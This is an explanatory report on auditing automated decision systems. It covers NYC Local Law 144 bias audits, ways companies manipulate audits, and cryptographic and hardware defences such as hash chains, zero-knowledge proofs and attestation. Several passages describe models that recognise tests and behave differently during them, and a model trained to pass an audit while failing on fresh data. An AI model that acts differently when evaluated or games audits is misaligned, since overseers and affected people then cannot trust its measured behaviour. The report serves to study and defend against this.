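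| Breakdown by group | The same rate by sex, age and nationality, with the number of people in each group |

The denominator is the part of an entry that is easiest to omit without anyone noticing. A count of how often people took over from a driverless car means little without the distance the car drove. The entry should also list exclusions, since a hospital told that a model catches 60% of sepsis cases would want to know that the figure leaves out nearly a third of all sepsis cases.

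Establishing ground truth is usually the most expensive part of an audit. Two reviewers should judge some of the same cases independently, because if they disagree about one case in ten, a measured error rate of 5% may mostly reflect inconsistent reviewing rather than the tool's errors. This work can also burden innocent people. A welfare office that wants to estimate how much fraud its tool misses has to investigate a random sample of unflagged applicants, whom it has no reason to suspect.

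Breaking results down by group takes a larger sample, as Amsterdam's pilot showed. It also requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and auditors of hiring tools often don't have that information. The agency also has to choose the groups before it sees the results. Otherwise it can report only the comparisons that came out well, or miss a group, as Amsterdam missed parents.

The purpose has to come first because it determines the rest, but the people who bear the errors may not share the agency's view of it. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University told the National Academies workshop that frontline workers and community members seldom have real power over how evaluators measure AI. Amsterdam consulted a council of benefit recipients and advocates, and removed some variables at its request. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the council still advised the city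 to stop. None of the city's fairness metrics covered the council's objection, which was that running everyone's personal data through a model to find fraud was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

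## What New York City's required bias audits revealed

Unlike Amsterdam, which chose a fairness metric for its own software, New York City chose one for every employer covered by its Local Law 144. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, so it is a good place to look for evidence on whether legal mandates yield useful audits.

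### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

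Whether an employer needs an audit therefore depends on how it uses the software. Suppose two banks lease the same program for ranking applicants. One gives the program's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, while the other does the reverse. Only the first bank needs an audit. DCWP kept this test in its final rules. While the agency was drafting them, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* had warned that the test would leave out most job seekers scored by software, because people usually make the final choice after the software has sorted the candidates.

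DCWP told auditors that the law covers jobs located in the city, and fully remote jobs if the employer's only office is there.

A covered employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The notice must tell candidates they can ask for an alternative, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

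Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose software advances men at twice the rate of women can keep using it as long as the employer publishes the figures, though other laws against discrimination still apply. According to Wright and colleagues, the idea was that job seekers would use the published results to avoid biased tools, and employers would choose fairer ones to avoid losing candidates or being sued.

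### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for women and 1 for men.

That puts women exactly at the threshold of the *four-fifths rule*, a guideline US federal agencies have used since 1978. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, calls it only a rule of thumb, and courts can reach a different conclusion from the one the ratio suggests.

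With 100 applicants in each group, the ratio is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around 0.8 runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the software might be selecting women at a much lower rate than the rule allows or at a slightly higher rate than men. With 10,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to between 0.78 and 0.83. The law requires the ratio but sets no pass mark, and an auditor can publish 0.8 without saying how precise it is.

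Many tools give candidates a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the sample median. This can hide a large difference among the top candidates. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the official impact ratio is 1. But if men have 15 of the 20 highest scores, an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33.

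Auditors repeat the calculation for each sex, each of seven racial or ethnic groups and each combination of the two, giving up to 23 ratios. They may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's selection rate and number of applicants, according to Mondaq's *New York City Releases Final Rules Implementing Local Law 144*. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, auditors left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

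### What 116 audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law from July 2023 to early November 2024. DCWP kept no public collection, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, software vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the issue, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

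The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry survey had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications. Together, these figures suggest that the public saw results for only a small share of the tools in use. They don't show what share of companies broke the law, because not all such software ranks candidates and not all of those companies hire in New York.

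In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure overstates the problem, because an audit with many ratios is more likely to include a low one by chance, especially when some groups are small. When Gerchick and colleagues examined each breakdown separately (by sex, by race, or by both together), 23% contained a ratio below 0.8. None of the breakdowns by sex alone did. In 41% of the breakdowns with a low ratio, a non-white group had a selection rate less than four-fifths that of white applicants. The other breakdowns with a low ratio showed no clear pattern.

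Some employers posted audits that contained little of their own data. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. Pooling can hide a bad result at one employer. If nine employers each advance 50 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women, and a tenth advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the tenth has an impact ratio of 0.6, but the pooled ratio, which all ten can publish, is 0.92.

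Gerchick and colleagues also found what they call silent duplicates, identical results that appeared more than once without explanation. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, all conducted by DCI Consulting Group, that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. Pooled data would be a legitimate explanation, but the reports did not make clear whether the data had been pooled.

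If an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use "test data" instead, and 16% of the reports did. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores have roughly the same distribution in every group, so the impact ratios tend towards 1 no matter how the real tool treats people. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Neither audit gave job seekers any information about bias in the tool.

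The audits also differed in how they calculated impact ratios. The rules require auditors to divide by the highest selection rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Most of these came from DCI's audits of HireVue tools, where the method of combining data sometimes meant that groups were compared with one that didn't have the highest selection rate.

Companies still advertised the results. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were not "influenced by any biases", though the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most of the applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The law doesn't define a passing result, so the auditor had to set its own standard, and the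 word "passed" made the results useful for audit-washing.

### How much missing data could change the results

Applicants don't always disclose their sex or race, and 83% of the audits were missing some of this information. In several audits, applicants whose sex or race was unknown far outnumbered the rest. Auditors leave these applicants out of the impact ratio and report only their number.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move each ratio. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and a further *x* applicants are of unknown group. If all *x* belonged to this group and the software rejected them all, the group's selection rate would be *s* / (*n* + *x*). If it selected them all, the rate would be (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). The true rate must lie somewhere between:

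*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The method holds the selection rate of the most selected group fixed. Dividing both ends of the range by that rate gives the lowest and highest possible impact ratios.

The earlier example could also have included 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120, or 33%, and their impact ratio 0.67. If it advanced them instead, the rate would be 60 / 120, or 50%, and the ratio 1. With sex unknown for only 9% of applicants, an auditor could not tell whether women were at parity with men or well below the four-fifths line.

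Milder assumptions narrow the range. Half the known applicants were women, so the auditor might assume that 10 of the 20 unknown applicants were too. The auditor could also find out what happened to the 20, since the employer knows whom its software advanced even when it doesn't know their sex. If the software advanced nine of them and rejected 11, the worst case for women is that only the 11 rejected applicants were women, and the best case is that only the nine who advanced were.

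| What the auditor assumes or knows about the 20 | Lowest ratio for women | Highest ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| All were women | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Ten were women | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Any mix, but nine of the 20 advanced | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Among the audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. The figure was 28% under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest.

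The 70% figure counts how many ratios the missing data leaves in doubt when each is considered separately. It doesn't estimate how many tools break the four-fifths rule, because the calculation puts the same missing people into each group in turn, and they can't all have been women for one ratio and all men for the next. The figure also reflects groups with so few known applicants that a handful of unknown ones can move the ratio almost anywhere. But Gerchick and colleagues think the milder assumption is also unlikely to hold, because people who withhold their race or sex probably differ from those who disclose it. Neither percentage measures how much discrimination occurred. Together they show that a reader can't treat a published ratio of 0.85 or 0.9 as evidence that a tool meets the rule without knowing how many applicants the auditor left out.

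### Null compliance

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. But the researchers had added employers they already knew had posted audits, which would tend to raise the count.

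The students found no audit for about 95% of these employers, but Wright and colleagues say nobody outside the companies can know how many of them broke the law. One of these employers might not use the kind of tool the law covers, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might never have heard of the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have commissioned an audit and hidden a bad result. It might also have sent its notice by email, or posted everything on a page that the students didn't find. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which outsiders can't tell the lawful explanations from the unlawful ones, *null compliance*. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

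The narrow definition exempted some tools and also left the number of employers the law covers unknown, so nobody can calculate what share of them obey it.

Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant build a case against the employer, and federal law does not protect companies that disclose such figures, whether voluntarily or because a city requires it. If DCWP fined an employer $1,500 a day for a whole year, the total would be $547,500, and Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination suit can cost much more. In interviews for a companion study, auditors told members of the team that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the four-fifths line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

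The published results fit that account without proving it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the Cornell reports (2.3%) were below 0.8. This is compatible with the later finding that 53% of audits contained a low ratio, because the Cornell reports held about 30 ratios each on average. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are distributed at random, about half of all reports that size will contain at least one. The second collection was also larger and ran for another year.

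The law did little for the job seekers it was meant to help. Students searching for audit reports clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often found none. The reports they did find contained tables of ratios with hardly any explanation. Job seekers also could not compare the software with human recruiters, who may be more biased, because no law requires employers to publish recruiters' selection rates.

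### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's work on the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It concluded that enforcement was ineffective.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. One reason may be that the complaint system didn't work. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. Timko and Schmidt, who wrote it, work for DCI, which sells these audits. Job seekers also have to know that a tool was used and that the law covers it before complaining.

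DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and publication. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and one company could account for several. Still, the difficulty of the subject does not easily explain the difference, because DCWP used neither its formal workbook for such reviews nor its arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office.

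DCWP chose the 32 companies from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of companies known to have posted audits. It could therefore find faulty audits, but not employers that had failed to post a required one. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely attempted it.

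DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints through a broken helpline wouldn't see much evidence either way. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and more use of interviews and software demonstrations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, including those hidden by null compliance, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

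Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became DCWP's commissioner at the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus that includes algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

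These changes make enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but they don't show that it has begun. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that enforcement could tighten quickly if DCWP carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

### A failed idea or a badly designed law?

This record could be read as evidence that mandated audits don't work. Companies interpreted the law as narrowly as they could, published little, and sometimes published numbers unrelated to their own hiring, much as critics of auditing had predicted. But the record could also reflect a poorly written law that New York hardly enforced, in which case it is weak evidence about how a well-written and enforced law would work.

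The ten recommendations that Gerchick and colleagues make for future laws help to separate the two, since each responds to a particular fault.

| Recommendation | What went wrong in New York |
|---|---|
| Put all audits in one public collection, and at a standard web address | Finding 44 reports took hundreds of hours |
| Keep old audits online | Some new audits overwrote the previous year's |
| Require a standard, machine-readable format | 86% of audits lacked the date when the employer first used the tool |
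| Cover more groups, such as disabled, pregnant and older people | Nearly all audits covered only sex and race |
| Give auditors more access | Auditors struggled to get the data they needed |
| Analyse applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and publish bounds | 83% of audits lacked data on some applicants |
| Explain any pooling, and measure bias at the cut-off scores employers use | Pooled data and the median hid what each employer did |
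| Set rules for an auditor's overall verdict | Auditors invented their own |
| Disclose who reviews the results and how the company responds | Readers couldn't tell whether anyone acted on a low ratio |
| Monitor employers, penalise missing audits, and register audits before a tool goes into use | The researchers knew of no enforcement action |

The city could have avoided most of these faults at little cost by making different choices. A public collection of audits is inexpensive. An auditor who has the scores can calculate ratios at the employer's real cut-off as easily as at the median, and can check what happened to applicants of unknown race. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also left auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. On these points the evidence favours the second reading.

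Registration would reduce null compliance the most, but only with a broader definition of covered software. Otherwise, employers could decide that their software isn't covered and not register it. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, whatever the employer claims to do with the result. DCWP could then check whether an employer uses such a system, which is much easier than checking how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

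Other problems would remain even if the law were better drafted. Software vendors hold much of the information that auditors need, and a city has little power over a vendor based elsewhere, though a state or national legislature might have more. Employers would still be publishing evidence that others could use against them in court. Protecting them from lawsuits over what they disclose would make them more willing to publish, but it would disadvantage the applicants they had rejected. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, which would attach consequences to low ratios but also give employers a stronger reason to choose data that put them above the minimum. Gerchick and colleagues accept that even all ten of their recommendations would probably not be enough.

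Supporters of mandates also have to explain why the law was badly designed. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying helped shape the definition of a covered tool. If companies can usually weaken an audit law before it takes effect, well-designed ones may be possible but rare. One city is too little evidence to tell whether they usually can. It is also unknown whether New York's audits reduced discrimination, because nobody measured selection rates across the city's employers before and after the law. At least one employer told the Cornell team that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which may have helped applicants or merely returned them to biased recruiters.

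Legislators are already drawing different lessons. A bill before New York's City Council, Introduction 2602, would require a third party to validate AI systems before anyone sells or uses them (Tomkowitz, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce opposed that requirement in its testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. In Illinois, using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment has been a civil rights violation since January 2026. New York's law left out such a standard, but Illinois doesn't require audits to check whether employers meet it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's. It keeps the notices to candidates but not the audits, although a court may consider an employer's bias testing if someone sues.

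## Whether performance records can be manipulated, and how tampering is detected

A careful reader of the published reports could find most of the faults in New York's audits, but a company that set out to deceive its auditor would leave fewer signs. There are four threats, and a defence against one may not protect against the others.

If a company picks the cases an auditor sees, or publishes a sample of its decisions as evidence of fairness, it can leave out the unfavourable ones without falsifying anything.

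Someone can alter the records afterwards, for example by deleting a day on which the software made many mistakes.

A company can show the auditor a different system from the one in use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, which lets the public search the company's advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The deleted ads were real scams, but the regulators got a false impression of how many remained.

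A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, even if nobody at the company intended this. Rao and colleagues reported for NIST that some models have detected that they were being evaluated.

### Why a few queries cannot certify a flexible model

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined the term for promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. They imagined a company whose customers demand an explanation of its model's decisions. Their test model used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and its rate of positive predictions differed between men and women by 13 percentage points. They then had a program search for short lists of if-then rules that gave similar answers with a smaller gap. The best list agreed with the model on 90.8% of decisions and had a gap of 5.8 points. A company could present such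 a list as a fair summary of its model, which would hide more than half of the model's gap.

An auditor can ignore explanations and query the model directly, but then a few false answers may be enough to pass. Suppose a regulator tolerates a gap of 5 points between men's and women's approval rates, and a lender's true gap is 6. The auditor submits 200 men and 200 women. Each woman the lender falsely reports as approved raises the women's rate by half a point, so two false answers out of 400 bring the gap down to the limit. Godinot and colleagues give the general rule:

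false answers needed ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, one false answer would be enough.

The lender could also answer honestly and change its model the next day. To allow for this, *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) defines a *manipulation-proof* audit as one whose estimate stays accurate whichever model the company switches to, provided the new model gives the same answers to the questions the auditor has already asked. This condition is reasonable because the auditor can ask those questions again.

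Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that when a model can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing audit questions protects better than random sampling. Such a model can memorise its answers about the people in the audit and treat everyone else differently, so its decision about one person is no guide to its decision about another. Even random sampling gives little protection. If a lender is audited on the approval rate for men minus the rate for women, the gap can lie anywhere from −1, where it approves every woman and no men, to 1, where it does the opposite, a range of 2. After an audit of 10% of each group, the lender could still change its other decisions to produce gaps across a range of 1.8.

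Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a company can widen the gap after an audit of a given size. Let *N* be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, *B* the number of people the auditor can check, and *s* the size of the larger group. However the auditor chooses whom to check, a company with a completely flexible model can widen the gap by at least:

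(*N* − *B*) / *s*

A lender might approve 300 of 500 men and 275 of 500 women, a gap of 5 percentage points. It could widen the gap by approving any of the 200 men it had rejected or rejecting any of the 275 women it had approved, so *N* is 475. If the auditor checks 100 of these 475 people, the lender can still widen the gap by up to (475 − 100) / 500, or 75 points. After 400 checks, it can widen the gap by up to 15 points.

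These are worst cases. A lender that widened its gap by 75 points would attract attention without any audit, and ordinary models are not completely flexible. When Verma, Manisha and Gujar tried the manipulation with ordinary models, the gap always grew by less than the formula allows. In the 2024 experiments, simple models trained on large datasets left companies little room to manipulate. Ordinary sampling statistics still hold for a system that answers truthfully and stays the same, but the theorems show that an auditor can't establish either condition from the answers alone.

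### How outside data helps

To catch false answers, an auditor needs something to compare them with. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that an auditor who relies on a single interface run by the company cannot detect manipulation if the manipulated answers meet the fairness standard. The paper proposes comparing that interface with a source the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. Researchers made a similar comparison during the 2024 European elections and found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one.

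An auditor can detect manipulation by comparing two sources even if they don't match perfectly. In a simulation with census data, the auditor had to guess people's sex from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. Wrong guesses caused some mismatches, so the auditor raised an alarm only when there were more mismatches than these errors could explain. With 127 cross-checks among 750 queries, the auditor detected manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor has to estimate the error rate from outside data, because a company that supplied the estimate could inflate it to hide its false answers.

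An auditor can also collect cases whose correct answers are known. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, found that this helps only if the auditor keeps the cases secret. A company that knows which answers the auditor expects can always find a set of answers that looks both accurate and fair. Even with secret cases, false answers can pass for ordinary mistakes. Honest models in the experiments were wrong about 10% to 20% of the time, and a dishonest company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. More queries made deception impossible on one easy task, recognising whether a person in a photograph was smiling, but some deception remained possible on the other tasks even after 5,000 queries.

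In a 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues instead propose hiding which answers the auditor checks. For example, the company answers 2,000 questions, and the auditor retrieves 400 of the answers through an encrypted lookup that does not reveal which 400. In the lender's case, reducing the gap from 6 points to 5 across all 2,000 would take ten false answers instead of two. That is the same share, but a random 400 would still show a gap above the limit about half the time. To pass reliably, the lender would have to falsify a larger share, making it more likely to falsify the answer to one of the few planted questions whose true answers the auditor already knows.

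In their experiments, this often roughly doubled the chance of detecting manipulation. The real gain may be smaller, because they assumed a number of false answers that would be enough to pass, and a clever company might need fewer. Manipulation was still hard to detect when one group was small. In a dataset where the smaller group made up about 8% of cases, detection was very unlikely even with 50 planted questions.

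### Making edits to a log visible

A performance record also contains months of past results, which someone could edit. One defence uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data. With a good hash function, nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint in practice. In a *hash chain*, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint also depends on all earlier entries.

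A simplified example shows how the chain works, though real fingerprints are far longer. Suppose a benefits agency logs the number of fraud flags from its software that staff overturn each day. To get each day's fingerprint, the agency multiplies the previous day's fingerprint by 31, adds the day's count, divides the total by 997 and keeps the remainder. On the first day, it uses 1 as the previous fingerprint.

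| Day | Flags overturned | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if Tuesday's count becomes 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12 | 43 | 43 |
| Tuesday | 47 | 383 | 353 |
| Wednesday | 15 | 921 | 988 |

On Tuesday, for example, 31 × 43 + 47 is 1,380, which leaves a remainder of 383 when divided by 997. The agency sends Wednesday's fingerprint, 921, to its auditor that evening. A month later, a manager changes Tuesday's 47 to 17. When the auditor recalculates the chain from the edited log, Wednesday's fingerprint is 988 instead of 921, so someone must have changed an entry.

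The protection works only if the agency sends the fingerprint to someone outside it. If the agency kept the only copy, the manager could recalculate the whole chain after the edit, and it would look consistent. The chain also can't be used to detect a false number if someone wrote 17 in the original entry on Tuesday.

Hash chains take little computation, but auditors may still struggle to combine logs from several organisations. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, reports that no single format for audit logs has been broadly adopted.

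### Fixing which model the auditor tested

A company can use a similar technique, called a *cryptographic commitment*, to lock in which model it submits to an audit. It combines the model with a secret random number and publishes a fingerprint of the two. Outsiders can't work out the model from the fingerprint, and the company can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the example of an insurer that uses a model to approve or deny claims. An auditor wants to know how accurate the model is, but the insurer doesn't want competitors to see it. A *zero-knowledge proof* can satisfy both, because it lets one party prove a statement to another without revealing anything except that the statement is true. The audit could go as follows:

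1. The insurer publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor supplies test claims and the correct decisions.
3. The insurer runs the model on the claims. Its software expresses the calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, and produces a proof that the committed model reached the stated score.
4. The auditor's software checks the proof without seeing the model or repeating the calculation.

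In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), such a proof for a language model makes public the model's general design, the test text, the commitment and the claimed score, but keeps secret the weights and the values the model computes along the way. The insurer can later give a customer the same kind of proof to show that the audited model decided their claim.

If a company sees the test cases before it commits, it can construct training data that makes the model pass the audit but fail elsewhere. Luck and colleagues built a model that scored over 99% on the audit data, so the proof of its score was sound, but it scored under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks. To prevent them, the company should commit first, and the auditor should then draw new cases that the company has not seen.

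Proofs are also slow to produce. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) timed proofs of single predictions on a workstation. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) timed proofs that a small image model's error was below a set limit. *zkComposer* (2026) measured zkGPT, an existing system for language models, on a machine with 192 processor cores.

| Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it | Source |
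|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model, 110 parameters | One prediction | 0.6 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | One prediction | 7.8 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| Small classifier of handwritten digits | Error below a limit | 0.4–0.5 seconds | *ZKP-FedEval* |
| Language model | 64 tokens (words or parts of words) | 147.7 seconds | *zkComposer* |

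The language model took less than a tenth of a second to generate those 64 tokens, so proving them took about 1,560 times as long. Checking a proof is much quicker, at about 0.15 seconds for the 110-parameter model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs, and concluded that the extra computation rules them out for frontier models.

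A company could spend less time on proofs by recording its answers in a hash chain and proving only a random sample of them. At 0.6 seconds per proof, proving one answer in 1,000 adds an average of 0.6 milliseconds per answer. If a company secretly used an unapproved model for 1% of 100,000 answers, a random sample of 100 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The company must not choose the sample, and nobody should choose it until the answers are in the chain.

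### Attesting which code ran

Secure hardware is a faster alternative. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that even the computer's operating system cannot read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes *remote attestation*, which lets the auditor check what is running there. The processor calculates a hash of the code it has loaded. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the processor returns a report containing the hash and that number, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved code. The random number shows that the report is not a copy of an old one.

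Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Attestable Audits* to run an audit in which neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other. The company loads its encrypted model into the sealed area, the auditor loads the encrypted test, and only the signed result comes out. The company therefore can't build a model around the test questions unless it learns them some other way.

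Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed area, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without one and $0.12 on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for such models. The audit cost about 48 times as much as normal use, but they expect graphics chips that support sealed computing to reduce this to about five times. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the graphics chip, so one version's score only roughly indicates the other's.

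Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. Repeating an audit on several vendors' machines would make a result harder to fake, but a flaw in any one machine could expose the model and the test.

### What cryptography and hardware cannot prove

None of these techniques can prove that the inputs were true. If a clerk at a benefits agency enters the wrong income for a claimant, the approved model will process that figure, the sealed hardware will attest that it did, and the hash chain will preserve the result.

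Fingerprints also can't prove that the log was complete. If staff deal with complaints by telephone and never record them, the fingerprints don't change. Even a complete log doesn't stop a company from giving regulators a misleading account of an accident, as the driverless-car company Cruise did after a crash in 2023.

Proofs that a performance figure is authentic also cannot show that the metric was the right one. Epic could have attached a valid proof to the accuracy figure for its first sepsis model, and the figure would still have included cases that doctors already suspected. Similarly, if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its score is authentic but does not reflect how it behaves outside the test.

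Scaramuzza and colleagues also point out that a proof about a committed model does not show that the company is using that model. The company could keep producing valid proofs about the audited model while serving customers a different one. To close this gap, it would have to provide proofs or attestations for the live service as well.

### Simpler checks

For most regulators, a hash chain with fingerprints stored outside the company is worth requiring now because it costs little. Zero-knowledge proofs make sense mainly for small models whose owners have good reason to keep them secret. Much of the remaining protection has to come from non-cryptographic measures.

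Auditors can make tampering harder by sampling without notice. An auditor who uses ordinary accounts gets the same treatment as other customers, provided the company can't tell them apart. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance, which gives a dishonest platform time to prepare. Changing that rule would help, but auditors would also have to vary their accounts and search terms. Meta could anticipate the Japanese regulators because it knew what they searched for. Unannounced sampling also works better for advertisements, which anyone can search for, than for benefit systems, where an auditor can't easily invent a claimant with a convincing tax history.

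Data held by third parties can reveal omissions that a hash chain cannot. If a court has overturned 300 of an agency's fraud decisions and the agency's log contains only 200 of them, the log is incomplete. Since many people never appeal, court records are better for finding missing entries than for estimating an overall error rate. The data must also originate outside the organization being audited, or it is not an independent check. Meta once supplied academics with data containing errors that undermined published research.

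Whistleblowers can reveal evidence of tampering that no query would find, such as a second set of records or an instruction to watch for the regulator's accounts. Meta's internal estimate of its income from scammers became public only because someone leaked it. Employees are more likely to come forward if the law protects them from dismissal and lawsuits. Investigators have to check their claims, which is easier when the company has kept a log that it could not alter undetected.

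## Whether performance data improves human oversight

Even a record that nobody has tampered with prevents harm only if someone acts on it. For individual decisions, that person is often a reviewer who sees the AI's output and can overrule it. Many laws rely on such reviewers, but much of the evidence about how well they perform comes from experiments rather than workplaces.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

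Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the overseers must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
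- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- bring the system to a safe stop

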